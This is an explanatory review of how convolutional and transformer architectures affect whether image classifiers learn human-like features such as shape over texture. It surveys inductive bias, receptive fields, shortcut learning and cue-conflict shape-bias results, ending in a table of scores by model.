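# How network architecture affects whether vision models learn human-like features

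## Convolutions, attention and what "human-like" means

An image-recognition network is a program that takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a guess at what the photograph shows. Engineers choose the network's structure, called its architecture, and a training procedure adjusts its millions of numerical weights, example by example, until most of the guesses are right. Two kinds of architecture dominate. In each layer, a convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position across the image. A vision transformer (ViT), presented by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Hybrids combine the two.

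On some standard tests, networks now name objects about as well as people do. These results don't show whether the networks use the same features as people, or how much the architecture affects this. A feature here is a property of the image that some number inside the network tracks. For example, the number might rise when the image contains a slanted edge, fur or a wheel. Features are called "learned" because training determines which properties the network tracks. A person might not notice these properties, or even be able to see them.

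Vision models are usually trained and tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its most common version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images; a larger one, ImageNet-21k, has 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported a human error of 5.1% on the 1,000 classes, based on one annotator who had first practised on a few hundred images. An answer counted as right if the true class was among five guesses. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first network to beat that figure, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. People's mistakes came largely from failing to tell very similar classes apart and from not knowing that a class was on the list.

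### Two rules for the same pictures

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a fully connected network, which has no convolutions, to tell stars from moons. In their toy training set, every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon was in the top left or bottom right, so the network could label every picture correctly by either shape or position. New pictures with the same layout could not reveal which rule it had learned, but pictures with stars in the moons' corners could. When position no longer matched class, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned the position rule.

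That network favoured position because of its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces this old idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. A learner needs some such bias to generalise at all, so the term is not a criticism.

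Architecture is one source of inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the position shortcut, but elsewhere in the paper they say only that convolutions make location harder to use, which is the safer claim. Preventing one shortcut also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended rule. In the toy dataset, the moons were smaller than the stars, so a network could also get every answer right by counting white pixels, which convolutions don't prevent.

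### What the layers take in and give out

A convolutional layer takes in a grid of numbers. A colour photograph at a common size is a grid of 224 × 224 positions, with three numbers at each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, typically covering 3 × 3 positions. The layer places the filter over one 3 × 3 window of the photograph, multiplies each of the 27 numbers there by the matching weight and adds up the products. It repeats this across the image, and the sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. A layer has many filters and so produces many maps, which the next layer takes in as the first layer took in the three colours. A simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, comes between layers.

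Because the weights are the same everywhere, moving the cat in the photograph moves the responses with it, a property called translation equivariance. The other built-in property is locality. A unit in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5, and one in the third on 7 × 7. This region is the unit's receptive field, and *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out that it widens with each layer but stays centred on the unit's location.

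A ViT starts by cutting the same photograph into squares, commonly of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches. It turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a second list, the position embedding, which marks where the patch came from. A self-attention layer takes in all the tokens and gives out the same number of tokens, each one rewritten in the light of the others. The rewriting goes as follows. From every token the layer computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all of them, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, and replaces the token's content with the weighted sum of all the values. In symbols, with D for the length of a query:

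A = softmax(q kᵀ / √D), output = A v

Several such operations, or heads, run side by side, and a small network then processes each token on its own. "Attention" is the name for the weighting and does not imply any similarity to attention in people. The weights depend on what the tokens contain, so a patch in one corner can draw on information from the opposite corner in the first layer.

Dividing an image into patches reduces computation. Comparing every pixel of a 224 × 224 image with every other would take about 2.5 billion comparisons per attention head, while comparing 196 patches takes about 38,000. Patches also build some locality into the design, because pixels in the same patch are processed together from the start. Beyond that, a ViT is given very little information about the layout of an image. Its position embeddings do not encode which patches are neighbours at the start of training,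 so the network has to learn this.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a hybrid that runs a CNN first and feeds its feature map to a transformer, with each position in the map as a token. The transformer therefore receives summaries of neighbourhoods instead of the raw pixels a plain ViT receives. Other hybrids mix convolution and attention more closely, or restrict some of the attention to small windows. *ACSAN* (2026), for example, builds convolution into the attention step and replaces the transformer's token-by-token layers with convolutional ones.

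In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) distinguishes hard inductive biases, which rule out some solutions entirely, from soft ones, which allow every solution but favor some over others. For example, fitting a very flexible curve to points on a straight line, with a penalty for each extra bend, produces the line even though the curve could have been far wigglier. His standard example of a hard bias is the CNN, which has no long-range connections and forces the remaining weights to be shared, whereas a transformer relies on soft biases.

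A hard bias helps most when data are scarce. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both designs on subsets of a private collection of 303 million images. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN that needs similar compute, when both were trained on 9 million images, but it did better with 90 million or more. Architecture alone does not determine how a trained network behaves, though. Wilson cites a 2023 finding that ViTs can be *more* translation equivariant than CNNs after training. In practice, artefacts of coarse sampling weaken the equivariance built into CNNs.

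### Kinds of training

Training adjusts a network to raise or lower a quantity called the training objective. In supervised training, each image comes with a label, the network assigns a probability to every class, and the objective is a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the correct label grows. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual penalty drives little further learning once a simple predictor works well enough.

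Self-supervised training uses tasks built from the images alone, without labels. One version hides patches of an image and trains the network to predict them. Another, which matters more for the comparisons with people, makes two altered copies of a photograph and trains the network to represent both in the same way. Contrastive methods also train the network to represent different photographs differently.

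*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. One network encodes the images and another encodes the captions. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training moves each image's encoding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the one whose encoding is nearest to the photograph's. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that network was trained on. CLIP is a training method rather than an architecture, and Radford and colleagues applied it to five ResNets and three ViTs.

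Any of these can be combined with data augmentation, training on altered copies of the images. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) used a fairly typical set of alterations: rotation, blanked-out rectangles, blur, distorted colours, added noise and a filter that picks out edges. Each alteration makes some rules less reliable. If the colours change at random while the label stays the same, a rule that depends on exact colour starts to fail during training, and the network has to find another. So augmentation is also a source of inductive bias, and its strength varies a good deal between models. CLIP, for example, was trained with only random crops.

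### Three yardsticks

Accuracy on ImageNet measures how often a network is right, but two systems can be right equally often for quite different reasons. For example, two observers who each classify 90 out of 100 pictures correctly may misclassify the same ten or a different ten each. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, add that the problem gets worse near the top of the scale, where both people and networks make few mistakes and accuracy barely distinguishes them.

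Researchers therefore use other measures, three of which recur in work on architecture. The first is whether a network relies on shape or texture. Given an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people mostly answer "cat", and researchers measure how often a network does the same. The second, error consistency, is the extent to which two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce (two observers who are each right on 90% of images will both be right or both be wrong on about 82% by chance). The third, evidence localization, is about which parts of an image a network's decision depends on and whether people depend on the same parts.

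That last measure reveals failures that a good score can hide. The shortcut-learning paper describes networks that recognised cows well on grass but not in other settings. It also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

A network that passes one of these tests may still work differently from people, just as two sorting programs can return identical lists by different methods. *Beyond accuracy* treats similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy. Human-likeness is also not always the goal, since in medicine one may well want a system that does better than people.

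Related work measures representational alignment, the similarity between a model's internal representations and those of people. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) estimated it by checking whether models and people choose the same picture out of three as the odd one out. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and a high score on the odd-one-out test does not by itself show that a system does so.

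### Architecture, data, objective, recipe

When a ViT is more human-like than a CNN on one of these measures, self-attention may not be the reason. Two models can differ in at least four ways: the architecture, the data (which images, and how many), the objective, and the training recipe. The recipe includes the augmentation, the regularisation (penalties and other devices that discourage memorising), the optimiser settings and the length of training. All four can change which of several equally good solutions a network finds.

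Published models usually differ in several of them at once, since most comparisons use networks that other groups trained for other purposes. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that in one of their own comparisons, only models within a family are directly comparable, because the families came from different sources and had different objectives and settings. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) compared a family of CNNs trained on labels with a family of CLIP-trained encoders as parts of a model of human behaviour. It acknowledges that the two families differ in both architecture and objective, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

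Architectures are easier to compare when the models are closely matched. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) criticize comparisons of ViTs with ResNets because the ViTs generally use newer training recipes. They instead compared ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, with a ViT of nearly the same size. Both reached 85.5% on ImageNet after supervised training, and they reached 66.3% and 67.0% after CLIP training. The two models in each pair still differed in other ways, including their use of texture. However, the networks were already trained, so Vishniakov and colleagues could not control the number or quality of images used to train each one.

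Training the networks from scratch is surer, because earlier training can't affect the comparison. Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) did this with CNNs and ViTs on biological images and found that inductive bias influenced the spatial scale of the features the networks learned (*Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*). The same approach can separate the effect of the training objective from that of the rest of the training recipe. Contrastive training normally uses heavier augmentation than supervised training, so if a contrastive network resembles a brain more closely, either the objective or the augmentation could be the reason. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports a test of this with one CNN, AlexNet, trained three times on ImageNet: once contrastively, once on labels with light augmentation, and once on labels with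 the contrastive method's augmentation. The heavier augmentation alone did not bring the network any closer to recordings from the mouse visual areas.

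## How convolution and attention steer what a network learns

Architecture affects what a network learns mainly by making some features easier to learn than others. Convolution makes it easy to learn small patterns that repeat across the image. Attention favors particular kinds of features much less, though it lets distant parts of the image interact from the first layer.

### How far a convolutional unit reaches

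When 3 × 3 filters move one pixel at a time (stride 1), each layer adds one pixel to either side of a unit's receptive field, so a unit after L layers depends on a window 2L + 1 pixels wide. After ten layers the window is 21 pixels wide, less than a tenth of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Covering the full width would take 112 layers.

Real CNNs widen the window in fewer layers by subsampling, or keeping only every second position of a feature map. After one such step, each 3 × 3 layer widens the window by four pixels of the original image instead of two, and after a second step, by eight. Pooling also shrinks the map by replacing each small block with its average or largest value, so a pattern that moves by a pixel often produces the same output. Many CNNs end by averaging each feature map over the entire image, which preserves how strongly each pattern occurred but discards its location.

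Even the 2L + 1 window overstates a unit's reach. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's output changes when a given pixel changes slightly. Pixels near the centre of the window matter far more, because they can influence the unit by many more routes. Take ten layers and, to keep the counting simple, a single row of pixels. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes from the input to the unit. Of these, 8,953 start at the central pixel and only one starts at each end of the window. If all the weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of routes, and with more layers the distribution approaches a bell curve. For n layers of k × k filters, its standard deviation is:

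σ = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

With ten 3 × 3 layers, the influence of input pixels along a row has a standard deviation of about 2.6 pixels, and about 97% of it comes from the middle 11 pixels of the 21-pixel window. This smaller region is called the effective receptive field. Its width grows only with the square root of the depth, so deeper networks use a shrinking share of their nominal window. But it grows in direct proportion to filter size, which is one argument for the large-kernel CNNs that came later.

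The mathematics assumes a simplified network, but real networks show the same gap between theoretical and effective receptive fields. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Its top units had a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide, but the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after. So training can widen a CNN's reach, but the network starts out strongly local.

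### What attention can reach and what it has to learn

In a ViT, a patch in the far corner is as easy to reach as the one next door, because all 196 can interact in the first layer. How much one patch draws on another depends on the score that compares its query with the other's key. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, write it in a form that shows the part played by position. Leaving out the scaling factor, the score between patches q and k is:

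A(q, k) = (x_q + p_q) W_qry W_keyᵀ (x_k + p_k)ᵀ

Here x is the content of a patch, p is its position embedding, and the two learned matrices W produce the queries and keys. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term that compares content with content, one that compares position with position, and two that compare content with position.

Without position embeddings, shuffling the patches would only shuffle the outputs, so a ViT would give a photograph the same label even if it were cut into squares and rearranged. A ViT can learn how patches are arranged only through those embeddings, which start out uninformative.

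Attention can imitate convolution exactly. Cordonnier and colleagues showed this for attention between pixels rather than patches, using position encodings that depend only on the offset δ between two pixels. They set the terms that depend on pixel content to zero and chose the position term so that the attention score is −α‖δ − Δ‖² plus a constant. The score is highest when δ = Δ, and as α grows, the softmax puts nearly all the attention on the pixel at that offset. Nine heads, each with a different Δ, can therefore cover the nine cells of a 3 × 3 filter, with each head applying the filter's weights for its cell. In general, K² heads can reproduce any K × K convolution. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) extended the proof to patches, where nine heads are enough for filters up to about twice the width of a patch.

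A proof that a layer can do something doesn't show that it will learn to do so in training. Cordonnier and colleagues trained networks of six attention layers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. When attention used the position scores from the proof and ignored content, the heads in the first two layers learned to attend to nearby pixels, and later layers attended to pixels further away. This network classified 93.8% of test images correctly, the same as a small ResNet. A version that had to learn its own position encoding got 91.8%, and one that could also use content got 87.1%. Cordonnier and colleagues attributed the last drop to the larger number of weights, which made training harder.

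### What an inductive bias saves

A fully connected network can imitate a CNN too, since training could set the unwanted weights to zero and make the others equal across positions. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) traces the CNN's need for fewer examples to how training treats the two designs. A fully connected network learns just as well if one fixed rule scrambles the pixels of every image, in training and in testing, because nothing in its random starting weights marks any two pixels as neighbours. Under ordinary gradient descent, the same is true if the rule rotates the data, so that each new number is a mixture of many pixels. Training therefore doesn't favour any rotated version of a task over the others, and the network needs enough examples to distinguish them all.

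Li and colleagues proved that a fully connected network can need many more training examples than a CNN to learn the same task. In their task, each input is a list of 2d random numbers, and the label tells whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. To get below a certain error, a fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to d², while the number a two-layer CNN needs does not depend on d.

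A second example from the same paper is closer to vision. The images are black strips of d pixels with two white pixels, either side by side or with one pixel between them, and the task is to tell the two patterns apart. A fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples to reach an expected error of 25%, which is 100 examples for a strip of 1,000 pixels. A CNN that fits nine training examples has a 99% chance of labeling every strip correctly, however long the strips are. Because it applies the same filter at every position, it can detect both patterns anywhere in a strip once it has seen each of them in one place. Li and colleagues describe this as a task of classifying local textures, and convolution reduces the number of examples needed most on tasks of this kind.

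These theorems don't directly cover ViTs, which share their weights across patches and so already have part of the advantage. Some of the scrambling argument still applies, because a ViT's position embeddings start out random. Unlike a CNN, a ViT would learn equally well if the patches in every image were rearranged by one fixed rule.

More data reduces the advantage. Each new example rules out some of the solutions that fitted the earlier ones, so the inductive bias has less influence on which solution the network learns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw this when they trained ViTs of different sizes. On ImageNet alone, their "Large" model (307 million weights) did worse than their "Base" model (86 million). The two were about level with the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, and the full benefit of the larger size appeared only with 303 million images.

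But this result is about accuracy. Adding more photographs of the same kind rules out only the rules that fail on them. In the star-and-moon example, a million more pictures with the stars in the same two corners would not have ruled out the position rule. So two architectures can reach the same accuracy on a huge dataset and still use different features.

*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) concludes that a weak bias hurts on small datasets because it makes optimisation harder. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation, overfitting, in which the network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. Park and Kim trained ViTs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with strong augmentation. When they shrank the training set, the ViT fitted even its training images less well, which is the opposite of memorising. Restricting attention to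 5 × 5 windows, on a grid of 8 × 8 positions, improved results on both training and test images. Park and Kim argue that attention's main strength is that its weights depend on the content of the image, and that its long reach was a handicap here.

### How far small patches go

A local design can be expected to favour texture, at least when texture predicts the label well. The main reason is that textures such as fur, scales and brickwork repeat across a surface and can be detected through a small window, so a single photograph may contain hundreds of examples for a shared filter to learn from. The arrangement of a head, a body and four legs occurs once per animal, and only units that respond to a large area of the image can detect it.

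Small image patches are evidently enough for a network to do well on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet-50 so that its top units depended only on small patches. Their network, BagNet, scores each patch separately for every class and averages the scores over the image, so the positions of the patches don't affect the answer. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, BagNet had the right class among its top five predictions for 87.6% of images. With 17 × 17 pixels the figure was 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet. Some of the clues it used were odd. For example, it often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

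Ordinary CNNs can use the whole image, but some behave much like BagNets. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, an older CNN, on versions of the test images that kept the local patterns but scrambled the overall layout. Its top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such images far harder to recognize. In another test, they masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together. If the patches contribute independently, the separate effects should add up to the joint effect. For VGG-16, the effects roughly added up once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts.

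BagNets are evidence about ImageNet as much as about convolution, because they show that the dataset rarely requires a network to use the arrangement of an object's parts. They don't show that texture alone is enough, since a 33-pixel patch can contain local shape, such as a flamingo's beak. A ViT could also classify images without using the arrangement of parts. Its patches are 16 pixels wide, almost the size of BagNet's smaller ones. Attention makes it easy to combine distant patches, and later experiments test whether a trained ViT depends on doing so by blocking attention between patches.

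### Features that are easy to read out

Other things besides locality make a feature easy to learn. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They first tested how well a linear classifier could recover each property from the upper layers of an untrained network. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture, in both AlexNet and ResNet-50. They then trained networks on pictures in which two properties predicted the label equally well, for example with every triangle red. The trained networks mostly represented colour rather than shape, and shape rather than texture, which matched the order before training. The less represented property sometimes became harder to recover than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

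A network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one is more reliable. In a test without images, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small fully connected network a simple feature that matched the label 80% of the time and a complicated one that matched it 90% of the time, and the network relied on the simple one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this ease "availability" and derives a theory of how it trades off against reliability. It also reports that the size, colour and spatial frequency of an image's background affect how readily a model learns the background as a shortcut.

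The preference order of colour, then shape, then texture fits poorly with the simple explanation that convolution makes texture easy to learn. Small windows were enough to tell Hermann and Lampinen's textures apart, yet two CNNs still favoured shape. Locality may make texture easy to learn without making it the easiest feature in every dataset. Natural photographs have rich, distinctive surfaces and could well produce a different order. The experiment included no ViT, so it doesn't show whether attention would change the order.

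### Measurements inside trained networks

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the internal workings of ResNets and ViTs, mostly after training on the 303-million-image collection. For each attention head, they computed the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws on. In the lowest layers, some heads drew mainly on nearby patches and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers all heads drew heavily on distant patches. When the larger ViTs were trained only on ImageNet, their lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and accuracy was much lower. A ViT can thus learn the locality that is built into a CNN, but it needs a lot of data to do so.

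They also compared layers by checking whether they treat the same pairs of images as similar. In ViTs, the lower and higher layers resembled each other closely, whereas the layers of a ResNet fell into distinct stages. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's. Within the ViT's first block, the heads with the shortest reach were the most similar to early ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as reach grew. This is fairly direct evidence that access to distant patches leads to different features, although the measure reduces each comparison to one number.

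Attention did not cause every difference between the networks. The ViTs' top layers preserved each patch's location better, but this advantage shrank when Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to average over all its patches at the end, as a ResNet does.

These early results come from plain ViTs and the ResNets of the time, and some later work agrees with them. *AttentionViz* (2023), a tool for visualising attention, also shows attention reaching further in deeper layers. It reveals heads that draw on patches in the same row or column, unlike a square convolutional filter. The training objective matters too, so measurements on label-trained ViTs may not apply to ViTs trained in other ways. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that contrastive training plays its main role in a ViT's later layers, while training to predict hidden patches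 plays its main role in the early ones.

Another line of work looks at spatial frequency. Low frequencies are the gradual changes across an image, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies are the rapid ones, such as hairs, grain and sharp edges. An attention head takes a weighted average with positive weights, which smooths out rapid changes. A convolutional filter can have negative weights, so it can subtract one neighbour from another and pick out an edge. As expected, Park and Kim found that in trained networks convolutions strengthened high frequencies and attention layers almost always weakened them. The exception was the early layers of the ViT, where attention strengthened them. When Park and Kim added noise to the images, high-frequency noise did more damage to the ResNet, and low-frequency noise did more damage to the ViT. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*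 (2022) filtered out the high frequencies and also found that CNNs depend on them more than ViTs do.

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) goes further and argues that attention blocks can act only as smoothing filters, and that extra heads and skip connections merely slow the loss of detail. This is hard to reconcile with Cordonnier and colleagues' proof that nine heads can reproduce any 3 × 3 filter, including an edge detector. Smoothing is probably a tendency that the early layers can overcome.

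Park and Kim then associate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture, and infer that attention favours shape and convolution favours texture. This inference is much weaker than the measurements, because a crisp outline contains many high frequencies, and the broad patches on a cow's hide are a texture with substantial low-frequency content. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks trained on texture-driven tasks learn low-frequency shortcuts, which is another reason not to equate texture with fine detail. Noise tests therefore can't replace a test that directly sets shape against texture.

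### Predictions for the three yardsticks

All this suggests that a CNN should rely on texture somewhat more than a ViT trained the same way. The prediction is weak because small patches are enough to score well on ImageNet with either design, and because what is easy to learn depends on the images as well as the network. Differences in training could easily have a larger effect than the choice between a CNN and a ViT.

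Error consistency is harder to predict from these mechanisms. Tuli and colleagues asked whether the greater flexibility of transformers leads to more human-like representations, but a network that can learn more kinds of solution may end up closer to people or further away. If CNNs' errors come mostly from misleading local patterns, and people's mostly don't, then a network that combines information from a wider area of the image should make errors more like people's. However, Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets and ordinary CNNs did well and badly on much the same classes, even though ordinary CNNs can combine information from much larger areas. Training on the same photographs may make networks fail in similar ways whatever their architecture.

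A CNN's decision should depend more on small patches that each add their own evidence, and a ViT's more on combinations of distant patches. Brendel and Bethge's masking results fit the prediction for CNNs: hiding a few of the most predictive 8 × 8 patches hurt VGG-16 more than it hurt deeper CNNs. Whether people would use the same patches is a separate question. For example, the fingers around the tench are a good clue for any network trained on those photographs, with or without attention.

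## The cue-conflict test and how each architecture scores

In ordinary photographs, shape and texture nearly always indicate the same class, since a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. To find out which cue CNNs use, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried removing the texture. CNNs recognised greyscale photographs about as well as people did, but they did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on drawings of the edges. This could simply mean that CNNs perform badly on kinds of image that weren't in their training data. So Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which look more like natural pictures but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

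### How the test works

The cue-conflict images come from style transfer, which combines the content of one picture with the style of another. The algorithm runs both pictures through a trained CNN, then adjusts the pixels of a new picture step by step until its CNN features resemble those of the content picture and certain statistics of its features resemble those of the style picture. These statistics record which local patterns occur together but not where they occur, so they can capture elephant skin without the elephant's outline.

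The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes. The classes were five kinds of animal, such as cats and elephants, five kinds of vehicle, and six everyday objects, such as clocks and bottles. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per class. An animal texture was typically a patch of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so a bottle texture was a picture filled with bottles. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations, five for every pairing of a shape class with a texture class. Eighty of these pair a class with itself and contain no conflict, which leaves 1,200 for the score.

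Ten people took the test in a laboratory. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The short exposure makes the comparison fairer to CNNs, which process an image in a single pass. Participants were told to click on the object they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks chose from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which Geirhos and colleagues mapped onto the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

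If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, the score is:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

The shape bias score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and there can be many of them. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of 22.3% for ResNet-50, with 67.33% of its answers matching one of the two cues. That is 808 of the 1,200 images, with 180 answers matching the shape and 628 the texture, so the shape bias is 180/808. The other 392 answers, about a third, don't affect the score. For EVA01-CLIP-g/14, a large caption-trained model, the figures work out to 690 shape answers, 355 texture answers and 155 that match neither, a shape bias of 66%. Tuli and colleagues, who found a higher shape bias in a ViT than in traditional CNNs, also noted that the measure excludes answers that match neither cue.

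### People and the first CNNs

People scored 95.9% for shape bias. The four CNNs, all trained on ImageNet, scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, they still showed a substantial shape bias. Four-year-olds already have a shape bias of about 90%, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025).

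A similar experiment appeared within weeks of the first. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects instead of using style transfer. The images included a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples and a camel with zebra stripes. People named the shapes easily. VGG-19, a CNN, chose from all 1,000 classes, and its first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the rest. For example, it labelled an airplane filled with otter fur "hatchet".

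From these results, the usual formula would give a shape bias of 5/9, or 56%, after excluding 31 of the 40 images. But Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the network assigned to the two labels, and the texture label scored higher on 23 images and the shape label on 17. With so few matching answers, it's hard to conclude much from either figure. The split between kinds of object is more informative. The shape label got the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but for only three of the 20 animals. One explanation Baker and colleagues offer is that training may teach a network to discount texture for a sofa, which can have any upholstery, and depend on it for a leopard, whose fur hardly varies.

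Baker and colleagues also tested VGG-19 and AlexNet on glass figurines and outline drawings, and neither network's top prediction was correct for any of them. In a final experiment, they disrupted the overall shape of objects but preserved local features. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Changing the local contours instead severely reduced the networks' accuracy but caused people no difficulty. So when a network's answer matches the shape in a cue-conflict image, it may have used only part of the contour, such as an ear or a wheel rim, rather than the whole outline.

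### How transformers got their reputation

ViTs entered the comparison in 2021. Naseer and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small ViT. Vishniakov and colleagues identify that paper as the source of the conclusion that ViTs are less texture-biased than CNNs, but criticise it, among other comparisons, for using ResNets with older training recipes.

Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021) tested twenty pretrained models in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*. The four CNNs averaged 25% and the fourteen transformers 37%. The paper highlights DeiT-tiny, which scored 29.37% with 5 million weights, while a ResNet-50 with 26 million scored 26.17%. ViT-L, with 304 million, scored 55.35%. But AlexNet, a CNN, scored 29.80%, slightly more than DeiT-tiny, and Swin-tiny, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, scored 25.21%, slightly less than ResNet-50.

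The comparison also included two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention and exchange information between patches through small fully connected networks. They scored 36.90% and 38.64%, about the same as DeiT-small at 38.26%, so a network evidently doesn't need attention to score like a mid-sized ViT. The absence of convolution's locality may explain the Mixers' scores, which would fit Swin's low scores. Another possible explanation is the heavy augmentation used in the Mixers' training. Morrison and colleagues don't list what data each model was trained on, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations.

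*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that training on larger datasets improved accuracy on images unlike the training set more than advanced architectures did, although transformers also had an advantage over CNNs. Accuracy on these images is a different measure from shape bias, but researchers could easily mistake a data effect of that size for an effect of architecture.

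### Scores by architecture

Newer models further complicate the comparison between architectures. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 classifiers, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included several self-supervised networks. The table gives a selection of the results. "ImageNet" means the 1,000-class version, though the models tested by Heinert and colleagues may have been trained on more than that. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are collections of 400 million and about two billion captioned images.

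| Model | Design | Training data | Shape bias (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | – | – | 95.9 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| AlexNet | CNN | ImageNet | 42.9 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | CNN | ImageNet | 17.2 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | ImageNet | 22.1 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | ecoset (1.5 million images, 565 everyday classes) | 34 | Lu and colleagues |
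| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo v3) | CNN | ImageNet | 30.9 | Kim and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (DINO) | CNN | ImageNet | 16.4 | Kim and colleagues |
| BagNet-33 | CNN limited to small patches | ImageNet | 6.2 | Kim and colleagues |
| RegNetY | CNN | ImageNet | 45.6 | Heinert and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CNN | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 33.3 | Vishniakov and colleagues |
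| ConvNeXt-Huge, CLIP | CNN | LAION-2B | 67.0 | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| DeiT-tiny | ViT | not stated | 29.37 | Morrison and colleagues |
| ViT-L | ViT | not stated | 55.35 | Morrison and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | ImageNet | 45.5 | Heinert and colleagues |
| BEiT | ViT | ImageNet | 48.6 | Heinert and colleagues |
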